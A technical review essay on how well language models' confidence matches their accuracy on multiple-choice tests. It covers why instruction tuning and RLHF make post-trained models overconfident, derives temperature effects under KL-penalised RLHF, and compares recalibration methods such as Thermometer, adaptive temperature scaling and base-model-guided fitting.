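MMLU and similar tests are public, so a model's training text may contain some of their questions with answers. This can make a model look better calibrated than it is on new questions. Suppose a model has memorised 40 of 100 questions and answers them all correctly at confidence 0.99, and its confidence on the other 60 is 0.15 too high. If the two groups fall in different bins, ECE is

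$$0.4 \times 0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.094,$$

although the error on unfamiliar questions is 0.15. Accuracy rises too, so a high score gives no protection against this problem.

Accuracy fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced the text of option (D), which is indirect evidence against Anthropic's models having memorised only the correct letters. A model that had would still have scored well, because the replacement doesn't change which letter is correct. The models could, however, have memorised the text of the answers.

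### What the published curves and errors count

Kadavath and colleagues drew their calibration curves from the probabilities of every option, right or wrong, sorted into ten bins with the same number in each. On a four-option test, the model's top-ranked options supply a quarter of these probabilities, so only two or three of the ten points on the curve mainly describe answers the model would give. Most of the other points describe options it gave a low probability, and these points will lie near the bottom of the diagonal if those options are rarely correct.

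They calculate ECE from only the top option in each question, and note that this gives a larger error. A reader therefore can't work out this ECE from their curves, or compare it directly with one that counts every option.

For an overconfident model on four-option questions, counting every option reduces the ECE to half or less, as with UnifiedQA in 2020.

### Newer base models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the calibration of six recent base models on MMLU, with no solved examples in the prompt and ten equal-width bins.

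| Base model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 | 0.040 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 | 0.062 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 | 0.103 |

Five of the six models have an ECE below 0.07 and accuracy far above guessing, so the finding isn't limited to the models of 2021 and 2022. The larger model was slightly better calibrated in the Llama and Qwen pairs and clearly worse calibrated in the Gemma pair.

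Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues probably counted only the top option in their published ECE figures, although they write that they counted all four. If all four counted, a model that is overconfident throughout couldn't have an ECE above half its error rate. One post-trained Gemma model got 43% of the questions wrong, which would limit its ECE to about 0.22, but its reported ECE is 0.38.

The sample also seems to have been small. All six accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the models were tested on MMLU's development set of 285 questions, five for each subject. With so few questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.04 or 0.05 by chance. If the sample was that small, the results for all these base models except the 27-billion-parameter Gemma are consistent with perfect calibration, and the small differences between them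 mean little.

In a second study, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) expanded an analysis from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that compared the model before and after post-training. They tried four prompts, each with three solved examples, and measured the total probability the models assigned to the four answer letters before renormalising. For base models, the average ranged from 16% to 59%, depending on the prompt. It was 24% with the prompt they chose because it worked best across all types of model.

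With so much probability outside the letters, the raw probabilities mostly reflected whether the model had followed the format. Renormalising greatly improved calibration in the example Müller and colleagues show, the base version of Mistral Small 3.1. They left out the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model because it had no answer letter among its 20 most probable tokens on any of 25,316 questions, under any of the four prompts. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got 73% accuracy from the same model with a different prompt.

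Across the base and post-trained models that Müller and colleagues tested, ECE was much higher on two reasoning tests than on MMLU. The tests were a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chance may account for part of the higher error on GPQA, which has only 448 questions, but the GSM8K version has thousands. A base model chooses a letter on these tests without first writing out any working, so its probabilities have to reflect how likely it is to be right about a calculation it hasn't done.

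## How instruction tuning and RLHF change calibration, from 2022

Post-trained models, which chatbots run on, are usually more overconfident on lettered multiple-choice questions than the base models they come from. The few experiments that separate the stages of post-training show that instruction tuning alone can make calibration much worse. Most of the evidence compares a model only before and after all of its post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF, which is often blamed for the overconfidence.

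### The first comparisons, 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues made one of these comparisons as a quick addition to their study of Anthropic's base models. They took a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless and plotted its calibration on three evaluations. Calibration was very poor, but dividing the logits by 2.5 largely repaired it on all three. This is a strong correction, which lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.76 and one of 0.90 to 0.55 on a four-option question where the other options share the remaining probability equally.

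The fact that the same temperature worked for all three evaluations suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the model's probabilities and left the information in them intact. Kadavath and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, in which RLHF models had bias scores very close to those of a base model run at a lower temperature. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

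OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. It plots calibration on a subset of MMLU for the pretrained GPT-4 and for the post-trained version, labelled "ppo" after proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Later papers quote the ECE values printed on the plots as 0.007 for the pretrained version and 0.074 for the post-trained one. A loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI gave them.

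The two plots don't separate the stages of post-training, because there is no curve for an intermediate version. OpenAI's RLHF also included extra safety prompts and rewards from classifiers that checked whether the model refused the right requests. The tenfold increase is therefore evidence about post-training as a whole, even though only one algorithm appears in the label.

The size of the error is also hard to compare with other results, because the curves include every answer option and it is unclear from the caption whether the ECE does too. If it does, and GPT-4 was consistently overconfident, the ECE couldn't exceed half the model's error rate. That limit is 0.068 at GPT-4's accuracy of 86.4% on the whole of MMLU. The printed ECE is 0.074, so either the subset was harder than the full test or the ECE includes only the top option. If it includes every option, the top-label ECE would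 be about 0.15 or more.

### Instruction tuning and RLHF measured separately

Zhu and colleagues, who tracked calibration through pretraining in Pythia, also tracked it through post-training. They tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on two sets of instructions and responses. Alpaca has 52,000 pairs, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. The other set has 11,000 English pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection written by thousands of volunteers. They sampled the two sets to the same size and trained for three epochs.

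They also compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight in the model, with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration most, and training on OpenAssistant harmed it less. LoRA did less harm than full fine-tuning on all three tasks (ordinary text, facts and MMLU), and further epochs of LoRA often raised ECE by only about 0.001. On MMLU, the models trained on OpenAssistant and the one trained on Alpaca with LoRA were better calibrated after one epoch than the original LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had become better at following the instructions in the prompt. With OpenAssistant, ECE rose quickly in later epochs.

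Accuracy stayed roughly stable while ECE rose with each epoch, which resembles the overfitting of the 2017 image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity, because a plot of the responses by meaning showed tighter clusters for Alpaca. They admit that this explanation is mostly intuition. The datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

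The RLHF stage started from the Alpaca-tuned model. A reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of responses from three language models, followed by three epochs of PPO. ECE did not get significantly worse, and it did not increase with more epochs.

This result counts against the claim that RLHF causes the miscalibration, but the test was weak. The team tested only one model, which was of modest size and already badly calibrated when they began. They also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, and LoRA had already limited the damage from instruction tuning. They conclude in their summary that RLHF helps maintain calibration, but they showed only that it did no further harm.

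*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also compares instruction-tuned models with models further trained by PPO. It measures the confidence a model states in its response instead of the probability of an answer letter. The table gives its results for Llama 3 8B, answering without written reasoning. SciQ contains science questions, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday ones. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the average stated confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin.

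| Test | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Instruction-tuned | 0.122 | 0.861 | 0.98 |
| | After PPO | 0.110 | 0.884 | 0.99 |
| SciQ | Instruction-tuned | 0.873 | 0.093 | 0.97 |
| | After PPO | 0.911 | 0.068 | 0.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | Instruction-tuned | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.93 |
| | After PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.94 |

After PPO, ECE fell on two tests and rose on the third. Implied confidence rose by about one point on all three, so whether ECE rose or fell depended on accuracy. The model was already close to certain before PPO, so its confidence could not rise much further.

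Instruction tuning without reinforcement learning can produce severe overconfidence. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested Pythia models and two Dolly models, which are Pythia models with added instruction tuning. The models classified 18,366 sentences, taken or paraphrased from medical abstracts, by which of four kinds of causal relationship each described.

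| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average entropy of the answer (maximum 1.39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 7 billion parameters | 0.251 | 0.131 | 1.32 |
| Dolly, 7 billion | 0.240 | 0.363 | 0.91 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.231 | 0.149 | 1.32 |
| Dolly, 12 billion | 0.212 | 0.564 | 0.53 |

With so many questions, chance can't explain the differences in ECE. But all four models did no better than guessing. The Pythia models had a low ECE largely because they spread their probability almost evenly over the options, while the Dolly models assigned high probabilities to their guesses. Instruction tuning can therefore make a model confident even when its accuracy is no better than chance. The comparison is weaker evidence about models that answer many of the questions correctly.

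### Other metrics and newer models

The effect of post-training also depends on how researchers measure calibration. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs’ Internal Confidence?*, compared base and post-trained versions of seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Post-training sometimes lowered ECE, as with OLMo-7B on HellaSWAG and Llama 3 8B on the humanities subjects in MMLU. In those cases, the classwise error, which counts the probability of every option, rose or barely changed.

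The results also depended on the scoring rule. When Oh and Hwang scored each option by the least probable token in its text, classwise error fell by between 1% and 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two of the tests. When they used the probabilities of the option letters, the error rose for every model on every test. They conclude that post-training consistently harms calibration under strict conditions, but a strict measure isn't necessarily the relevant one, and the results for top-label ECE were mixed.

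The models ranked in nearly the same order on every test. OLMo-7B always had the largest relative increase in error with letters, and Qwen2-72B always had the smallest. Oh and Hwang think the post-training data and algorithms explain this order. But a relative increase also depends on the starting point, so a base model with very little error can show a large one after a small absolute change.

A chat model normally receives its prompt in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. To test whether the template itself affects confidence, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave post-trained models the MMLU questions both in the chat template and in the plain format they used for base models.

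| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain format | ECE, post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

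On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points in the plain format, and the template added only another 2.7. The Brier score also got worse for all six models although accuracy improved, so the damage isn't an artefact of ECE's binning. The accuracies suggest that the test had only 285 questions. If so, the larger Llama's ECE increase in the plain format could be noise, but the increases for the Qwen and Gemma models are too large for that.

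Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call these models instruction-tuned, but the label covers everything their developers did after pretraining. Like the GPT-4 plots, the table can't show which stage changed calibration.

### Why a reward for correct answers raises confidence

Suppose that, among questions that look alike to a model, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. Log loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7.

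Now suppose that training gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model picks A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

This is 0.58 at $p = 0.7$ and reaches its maximum, 0.70, at $p = 1$, where the model always chooses A. The derivative with respect to the difference between the two logits is $0.4\,p(1-p)$, which is positive at every $p$ between 0 and 1, so training keeps pushing $p$ upwards past 0.7. The probability now sets how often the model chooses A and no longer estimates how often A is right.

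*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains overconfidence by contrasting likelihood training with reinforcement learning. Likelihood training, which includes pretraining and instruction tuning, leads to probabilities that match frequencies in the training data. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) weight each response by its advantage, a measure of how much better it scored than expected. This concentrates probability on high-scoring responses, which the paper concludes is fundamentally at odds with calibrated confidence.

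The argument explains why reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence, but it doesn't explain the Dolly models, which became overconfident through instruction tuning. Likelihood training calibrates a model only on text like its training text, and only if the model doesn't overfit. Instruction-tuning sets are small, and developers often train on them several times, which can cause overfitting. The responses in these sets also mostly state one answer plainly, so a model that imitates them may learn to commit to an answer whether or not it knows the subject. This second explanation is a plausible guess that these experiments don't test.

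### When one temperature can undo the change

Developers usually restrain RLHF by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. This changes the optimum. For a question with several possible answers, let $\pi_0(k)$ be the starting model's probability for answer $k$, $\pi(k)$ the new model's probability, and $r_k$ the reward. Training then aims to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_k \pi(k)\, r_k \;-\; \beta \sum_k \pi(k) \ln\frac{\pi(k)}{\pi_0(k)}.$$

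The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(k) = \frac{\pi_0(k)\, e^{r_k/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j \pi_0(j)\, e^{r_j/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r_k = \beta \ln \pi^*(k) - \beta \ln \pi_0(k) + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the terms in $\pi_0$ and leaves

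$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_k \pi(k) \ln \frac{\pi(k)}{\pi^*(k)}.$$

The remaining sum is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is proportional to $\pi_0(k)\,e^{r_k/\beta}$, so RLHF adds $r_k/\beta$ to each answer's logit.

Temperature scaling can undo this exactly if the reward is a multiple of the starting model's log probability, plus any constant. With $r_k = c \ln \pi_0(k)$ and $c$ positive,

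$$\pi^*(k) \propto \pi_0(k)^{\,1 + c/\beta}.$$

This is the same as running the starting model at a temperature of $1/(1 + c/\beta)$, so dividing the new logits by $T = 1 + c/\beta$ recovers the original probabilities. The $T = 2.5$ used in Anthropic's experiment would correspond to $c/\beta = 1.5$.

Other rewards change the confidences in ways that a single temperature can't reverse. The table compares three rewards on two-option questions, for a calibrated starting model. The first is the log-probability reward with $c/\beta = 1.5$. The second is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with $\beta = 1/3$. Because the starting model is calibrated, an option's expected reward under this reward equals its starting probability. The third is a fixed bonus for the starting model's first choice, large enough to multiply its odds by six. Each cell gives the new confidence, followed by the $T$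 that would restore the old one.

| Starting confidence | Log-probability reward | Reward for being right | Fixed bonus for the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 ($T$ = 2.5) | 0.73 ($T$ = 2.5) | 0.90 ($T$ = 5.4) |
| 0.70 | 0.89 ($T$ = 2.5) | 0.89 ($T$ = 2.4) | 0.93 ($T$ = 3.1) |
| 0.90 | 0.996 ($T$ = 2.5) | 0.990 ($T$ = 2.1) | 0.98 ($T$ = 1.8) |
| 0.99 | over 0.999 ($T$ = 2.5) | over 0.999 ($T$ = 1.6) | 0.998 ($T$ = 1.4) |

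Rewarding correct answers has much the same effect as pure sharpening when the starting confidence is moderate. A single temperature would then correct most of the miscalibration, which could be why 2.5 worked so well for Anthropic's model. The effect is less like pure sharpening as the penalty weakens. At $\beta = 1/3$, the largest $T$ in that column is about 1.5 times the smallest, and the ratio approaches 2.3 as $\beta$ approaches zero. This is consistent with Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier reinforcement learning.

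The fixed bonus is much harder to repair, because a temperature that corrects the answers at 0.90 would leave those that started at 0.60 at about 0.77.

A reward can also change which answer ranks first. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45, and the wrong one gets a slightly higher reward because raters like its style. If $r/\beta$ is 0.5 higher for the wrong option, its probability rises to 0.57, and no temperature can restore the original order. But a reward that depends only on tone may be the same for all four letters, in which case RLHF leaves their probabilities unchanged. The effect of RLHF on calibration therefore depends on what is rewarded, so results from one model may not hold for another.

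The derivation describes the optimum for the questions used in training. Real training stops short of that optimum. Most RLHF prompts are also requests for help rather than exam questions, so the probabilities of the answer letters change only as a side effect of training on other material, and the formula doesn't predict by how much.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) that alignment worsens calibration through preference collapse. Earlier work had used this term for what happens when training on human preferences makes a model favour certain responses far more than people do. The researchers argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts too much probability on one option.

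The formula for the optimum shows how the collapse can happen. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, and the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a rater prefers the first. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one response and the starting model gives both the same probability. The reward difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 0.70, matching its share of raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds become $e^{8.5}$, or nearly 5,000 to 1, so the model would almost never produce the response that the other 30% prefer.

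This account complements the argument about rewards for correct answers, because it applies even when the training includes no questions with right answers. It also applies beyond PPO: one of the models Xiao and colleagues tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, had gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

The explanation is weakest in going from whole responses to answer letters, because a strong preference for one style of response doesn't obviously make a model more confident that the answer is C. Overconfidence on exams after preference training is consistent with the explanation, but instruction tuning, which usually comes first, could also cause it. Testing the explanation would require measuring calibration after each stage, ideally with several values of $\beta$.

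Xiao and colleagues also report that models trained on preferences can typically regain calibration without losing accuracy, and they base their repair method on this finding. If they are right, these models still contain usable information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence in chat models. They showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The chat template marked the answer either as the assistant's own earlier message or as part of the user's message. They tested all four options of each MMLU question this way, including wrong answers the model would not have chosen.

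They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage that the model wrote, and a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher each measure was, averaged over the six models, when the answer appeared as the assistant's.

| Form of confidence | Increase in confidence (percentage points) | Increase in ECE (percentage points) |
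|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 9.8 |
| Written percentage | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| Phrase | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Confidence rose in all 18 combinations of model and method, but the amount varied a lot. For written percentages, the increase was 1.5 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 35 points for the larger Qwen.

The experimenters assigned the answers to the assistant, and the model had not worked them out in either case, so the effect comes from the label in the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call it an ownership bias. A simpler possibility is that the assistant's messages in post-training conversations are mostly correct while the user's are often mistaken, and the models have learned this pattern.

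The bias can't be the main cause of overconfidence on lettered multiple-choice questions, because the experimenter reads the probabilities before the model answers, and most of the increase in ECE appeared without the chat template. The bias matters more when users ask a chatbot how sure it is of something it has just said. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces the error without retraining.

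Asking models to state their confidence in words has given mixed results. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got the opposite result with Llama 3.1 70B in the chat template, where ECE was 0.414 for written percentages and 0.109 for letter probabilities. The difference may be partly because they asked about each option separately, so the four percentages did not have to add up to 100.

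### When the letter follows a long chain of thought

In the letter-probability results so far, the model chose a letter immediately. Reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length, write a chain of thought first. Few measurements of their letter probabilities exist, and there is a problem with applying the method to them.

Once a model has written several paragraphs that end in favour of B, the letter B is almost certain to come next. Its probability then reflects how clearly the text points to B, and most of the uncertainty lies in which chain of thought the model happened to write. The model's overall probability for B is an average over all the chains it could have written:

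$$P(B \mid \text{question}) = \sum_{\text{chains}} P(\text{chain} \mid \text{question})\; P(B \mid \text{question, chain}).$$

Suppose an experimenter runs the model ten times, and seven chains lead to B and three to C, each with a final letter probability of 0.99. A single run gives its own answer a confidence of 0.99, while the average over the ten runs gives B about 0.69. Temperature scaling can't recover that average from a single run's confidence. If nearly every answer has a confidence of 0.99, a fitted $T$ lowers them all to roughly the model's average accuracy. ECE would then be low, but the confidences wouldn't help identify the wrong answers.

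Averaging over many chains takes more computation and may still leave the model overconfident. Rewarding correct final answers favours the chains that most often succeed, for the same reason that it favours option A in the earlier example. *Know When You're Wrong* cites a 2025 study by Matsutani and colleagues, which found that reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning to fewer paths, while supervised training spreads it across more. If most of the remaining paths lead to the same wrong answer, the runs will agree and the average will be confident too.

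*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* measured the confidence Llama 3 8B stated in its GSM8K answers when it wrote out its reasoning. PPO raised accuracy from 55% to 74% and lowered ECE from 0.44 to 0.26. The implied average confidence was about 0.99 before and after, so ECE fell because the model was right more often, while its stated confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

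Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to the ages and sexes of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average stated confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average of 88%. Three texts are far too few for a general estimate of calibration, but Claude, a current post-trained model, was underconfident on this test, and a temperature above 1 would be the wrong correction.

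## Recalibrating post-trained models, from 2024

Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model on three tests. Chat models answer questions on many more subjects than those tests cover, often for users who have no labelled examples of the task. Since 2024, researchers have tried predicting the temperature for a new task, fitting one without labels, and retraining the model. Several of these methods work well without labels from the target task, but when such labels are available, it is hard to improve on plain temperature scaling.

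### Why one temperature may not be enough

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of four-option questions in history and law. It always assigns 0.95 confidence to its answer and splits the rest equally among the other three options. It is right 85% of the time in history and 60% in law. Calibrating the history answers requires a $T$ of 1.43, and calibrating the law answers requires 2.69. Fitting a single $T$ to both subjects by minimising log loss gives 1.96, which lowers every confidence to 0.725.

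| | History | Law | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| ECE, uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| ECE at the shared $T$ of 1.96 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The shared temperature improves calibration on the law questions but makes it slightly worse on the history questions, where it replaces overconfidence with underconfidence. ECE over the combined questions is zero because the overconfidence in law cancels the underconfidence in history.

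Fitted temperatures differ even more than this in practice. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted $T$ for four post-trained models on multiple-choice exam questions and on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, $T$ was 2.18 on the exam questions and 0.53 on Alpaca. Applied to the exam questions, where the model was already overconfident, the Alpaca temperature raised confidence further and increased ECE from 0.178 to 0.251. For a version of Mistral 7B, $T$ was 6.44 on the exam questions and 2.00 on Alpaca.

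Calibration also depends on the prompt. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, using the chat template made models more miscalibrated on the same questions, so a temperature fitted for one format may be too low or too high for another.

### Predicting the temperature for a new task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict a task's temperature from its questions alone. For each question $x_n$, the language model computes a final internal vector $\phi(x_n)$, from which it normally calculates its logits. The small network $\psi$ turns this vector into a number, and the average over the task's $N$ questions is the temperature:

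$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr).$$

Training $\psi$ requires labelled questions from other tasks. Training minimises the log loss on each of those tasks at the predicted temperature, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The language model's weights stay fixed, so its answers don't change, and the extra network makes it only about 0.5% slower.

The researchers tested Thermometer on each of MMLU's 57 subjects after training it on the other 56. They did the same with 23 tasks from BIG-Bench. The table compares Thermometer with a single temperature fitted on the other tasks and with one fitted on labels from the target task. Both models are instruction-tuned, and the figures are average ECEs.

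| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Shared $T$ from other tasks | Thermometer | $T$ from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, BIG-Bench | 0.233 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.044 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, MMLU | 0.181 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, BIG-Bench | 0.192 | 0.121 | 0.078 | 0.043 |

Thermometer beat the shared temperature in three of the four comparisons and tied with it in the fourth. The shared temperature still removed much of the error in all four, and it looks even better when measured by log loss. For LLaMA-2-Chat on MMLU, it achieved 91% of the improvement available from target labels, and Thermometer achieved 97%.

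The lowest ECEs on MMLU may be mostly noise. The average subject has fewer than 300 questions. If these were spread evenly over the eight bins that confidence can fall into on a four-option question, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

Labelling a few questions from the target subject is an alternative to Thermometer. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary temperature scaling matched Thermometer with about thirty labelled questions. Thermometer itself must be trained on a varied collection of labelled tasks. Its results improved sharply as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that.

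Thermometer transferred fairly well across benchmarks and model sizes. A version trained on BIG-Bench improved calibration on MMLU, and the reverse also worked. The temperatures it predicted for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 13-billion and 70-billion versions, so a developer could train Thermometer on a small model and use it on a larger one.

### A temperature for every token

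A single temperature fitted on ordinary text applies to every token, although only a few tokens in a response state facts. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that this leaves post-trained models overconfident on those tokens. Their method, Adaptive Temperature Scaling (ATS), adds one layer that uses the model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token.

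They trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a general set of instructions and responses, with a special loss. Let $y$ be the next token in the response, $p_i$ the scaled probability of token $i$, and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\ln p_y & \text{if the model ranks } y \text{ first,} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{V}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{V} \ln p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

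The first line rewards confidence in correct predictions. The second is lowest when all tokens have the same probability, so it raises the temperature wherever the model tends to be wrong. Ordinary log loss can lower the temperature for some wrong predictions.

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose the model's first choice is right with probability $q$ among tokens that look alike to the added layer. If the layer could set every probability freely, the loss at $\alpha = 0.5$ would be lowest when the first choice had probability

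$$q + \frac{1-q}{V},$$

which is almost exactly $q$. With $q = 0.8$, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would give 0.97 and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would give 0.73. A temperature can't set each probability separately, so real training only approximates this. The experiments roughly follow the pattern, though. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.197 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.125 at 0.5. It fell a little further at 0.6, but calibration on another test began to get worse.

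The table gives ECE for three post-trained models on MMLU and on two tests with free-form answers, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For the free-form answers, confidence is the average probability of the response's tokens. Xie and colleagues fitted the plain temperature on the same Alpaca GPT-4 data.

| Model | Test | Uncorrected | Plain temperature | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
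| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

ATS had the lower ECE in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-13b-Chat, however, the two methods nearly tied on ECE, and plain temperature scaling had the better Brier score, 0.185 compared with 0.200. ATS did not improve on the uncorrected model's Brier score in that case.

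Much of the plain temperature's weakness here may come from the data used to fit it. On MMLU, a temperature fitted on Alpaca GPT-4 lowered Llama-2-7b-Chat's ECE only from 0.298 to 0.270. When Shen and colleagues fitted the temperature on other MMLU subjects, the same model's ECE fell from 0.260 to 0.119, about as low as with ATS. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and averaged their results differently, but it suggests that fitting on similar questions can matter as much as using a more flexible method.

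As with plain temperature scaling, accuracy didn't change, but the order of confidences across questions can change. One answer's confidence might fall from 0.95 to 0.70 while another's stays at 0.90, which helps if the first answer is more likely to be wrong. Shen and colleagues also tried a separate temperature for each question, but found it slightly worse than one per task, so the evidence for finer-grained temperatures is mixed.

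### Using the base model instead of labels

Base models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so their probabilities can replace labels. *SupportCal* and an earlier method, DACA, run a post-trained model and its base version on unlabelled questions, then fit the post-trained model's $T$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities.

In its simplest form, matching the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's makes the post-trained model underconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), which introduced DACA, traces the problem to questions on which the two models choose different options. On those questions, the base model's confidence reflects the accuracy of its own answer, not the post-trained model's.

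Take a post-trained model whose logits are always 4, 2, 1 and 1, and suppose that both models are right 70% of the time. On 70% of questions, the base model agrees with the first choice and gives it 0.70, with 0.10 for each other option. On the remaining 30%, it gives 0.70 to the third option and 0.10 to each of the others. The best $T$ makes the average logit under the scaled probabilities equal the average under the base model's probabilities, which is

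$$0.7 \times 3.2 + 0.3 \times 1.4 = 2.66.$$

The result is a $T$ of about 2.6 and a confidence of 0.48, far below the accuracy of 0.70. Fitting only on the questions where the models agree, as DACA does, gives a $T$ of 1.4 and a confidence of 0.68.

Luo and colleagues found that discarding all the disagreements wastes information. The median disagreement rate was 28.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of math word problems. Calibration was best when they put back about half of these questions, and worsened as they put back the rest. They also proved that the fit has no finite solution if the average logit under the base model's probabilities is no higher than the plain average of the logits. In the example above, that would happen once the two models disagreed on at least two thirds of the questions.

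SupportCal keeps questions on which the two models disagree but gives them less weight. The weight depends on how close the base model came to choosing the post-trained model's answer. If the base model assigns a probability of 0.40 to its own choice and 0.30 to the post-trained model's choice, the ratio is 0.75. SupportCal computes the same ratio for a few other pretrained models of similar size, averages those ratios, and multiplies the average by the first ratio. If the average is 0.70, the question gets a weight of about 0.53, compared with 1 when the models agree.

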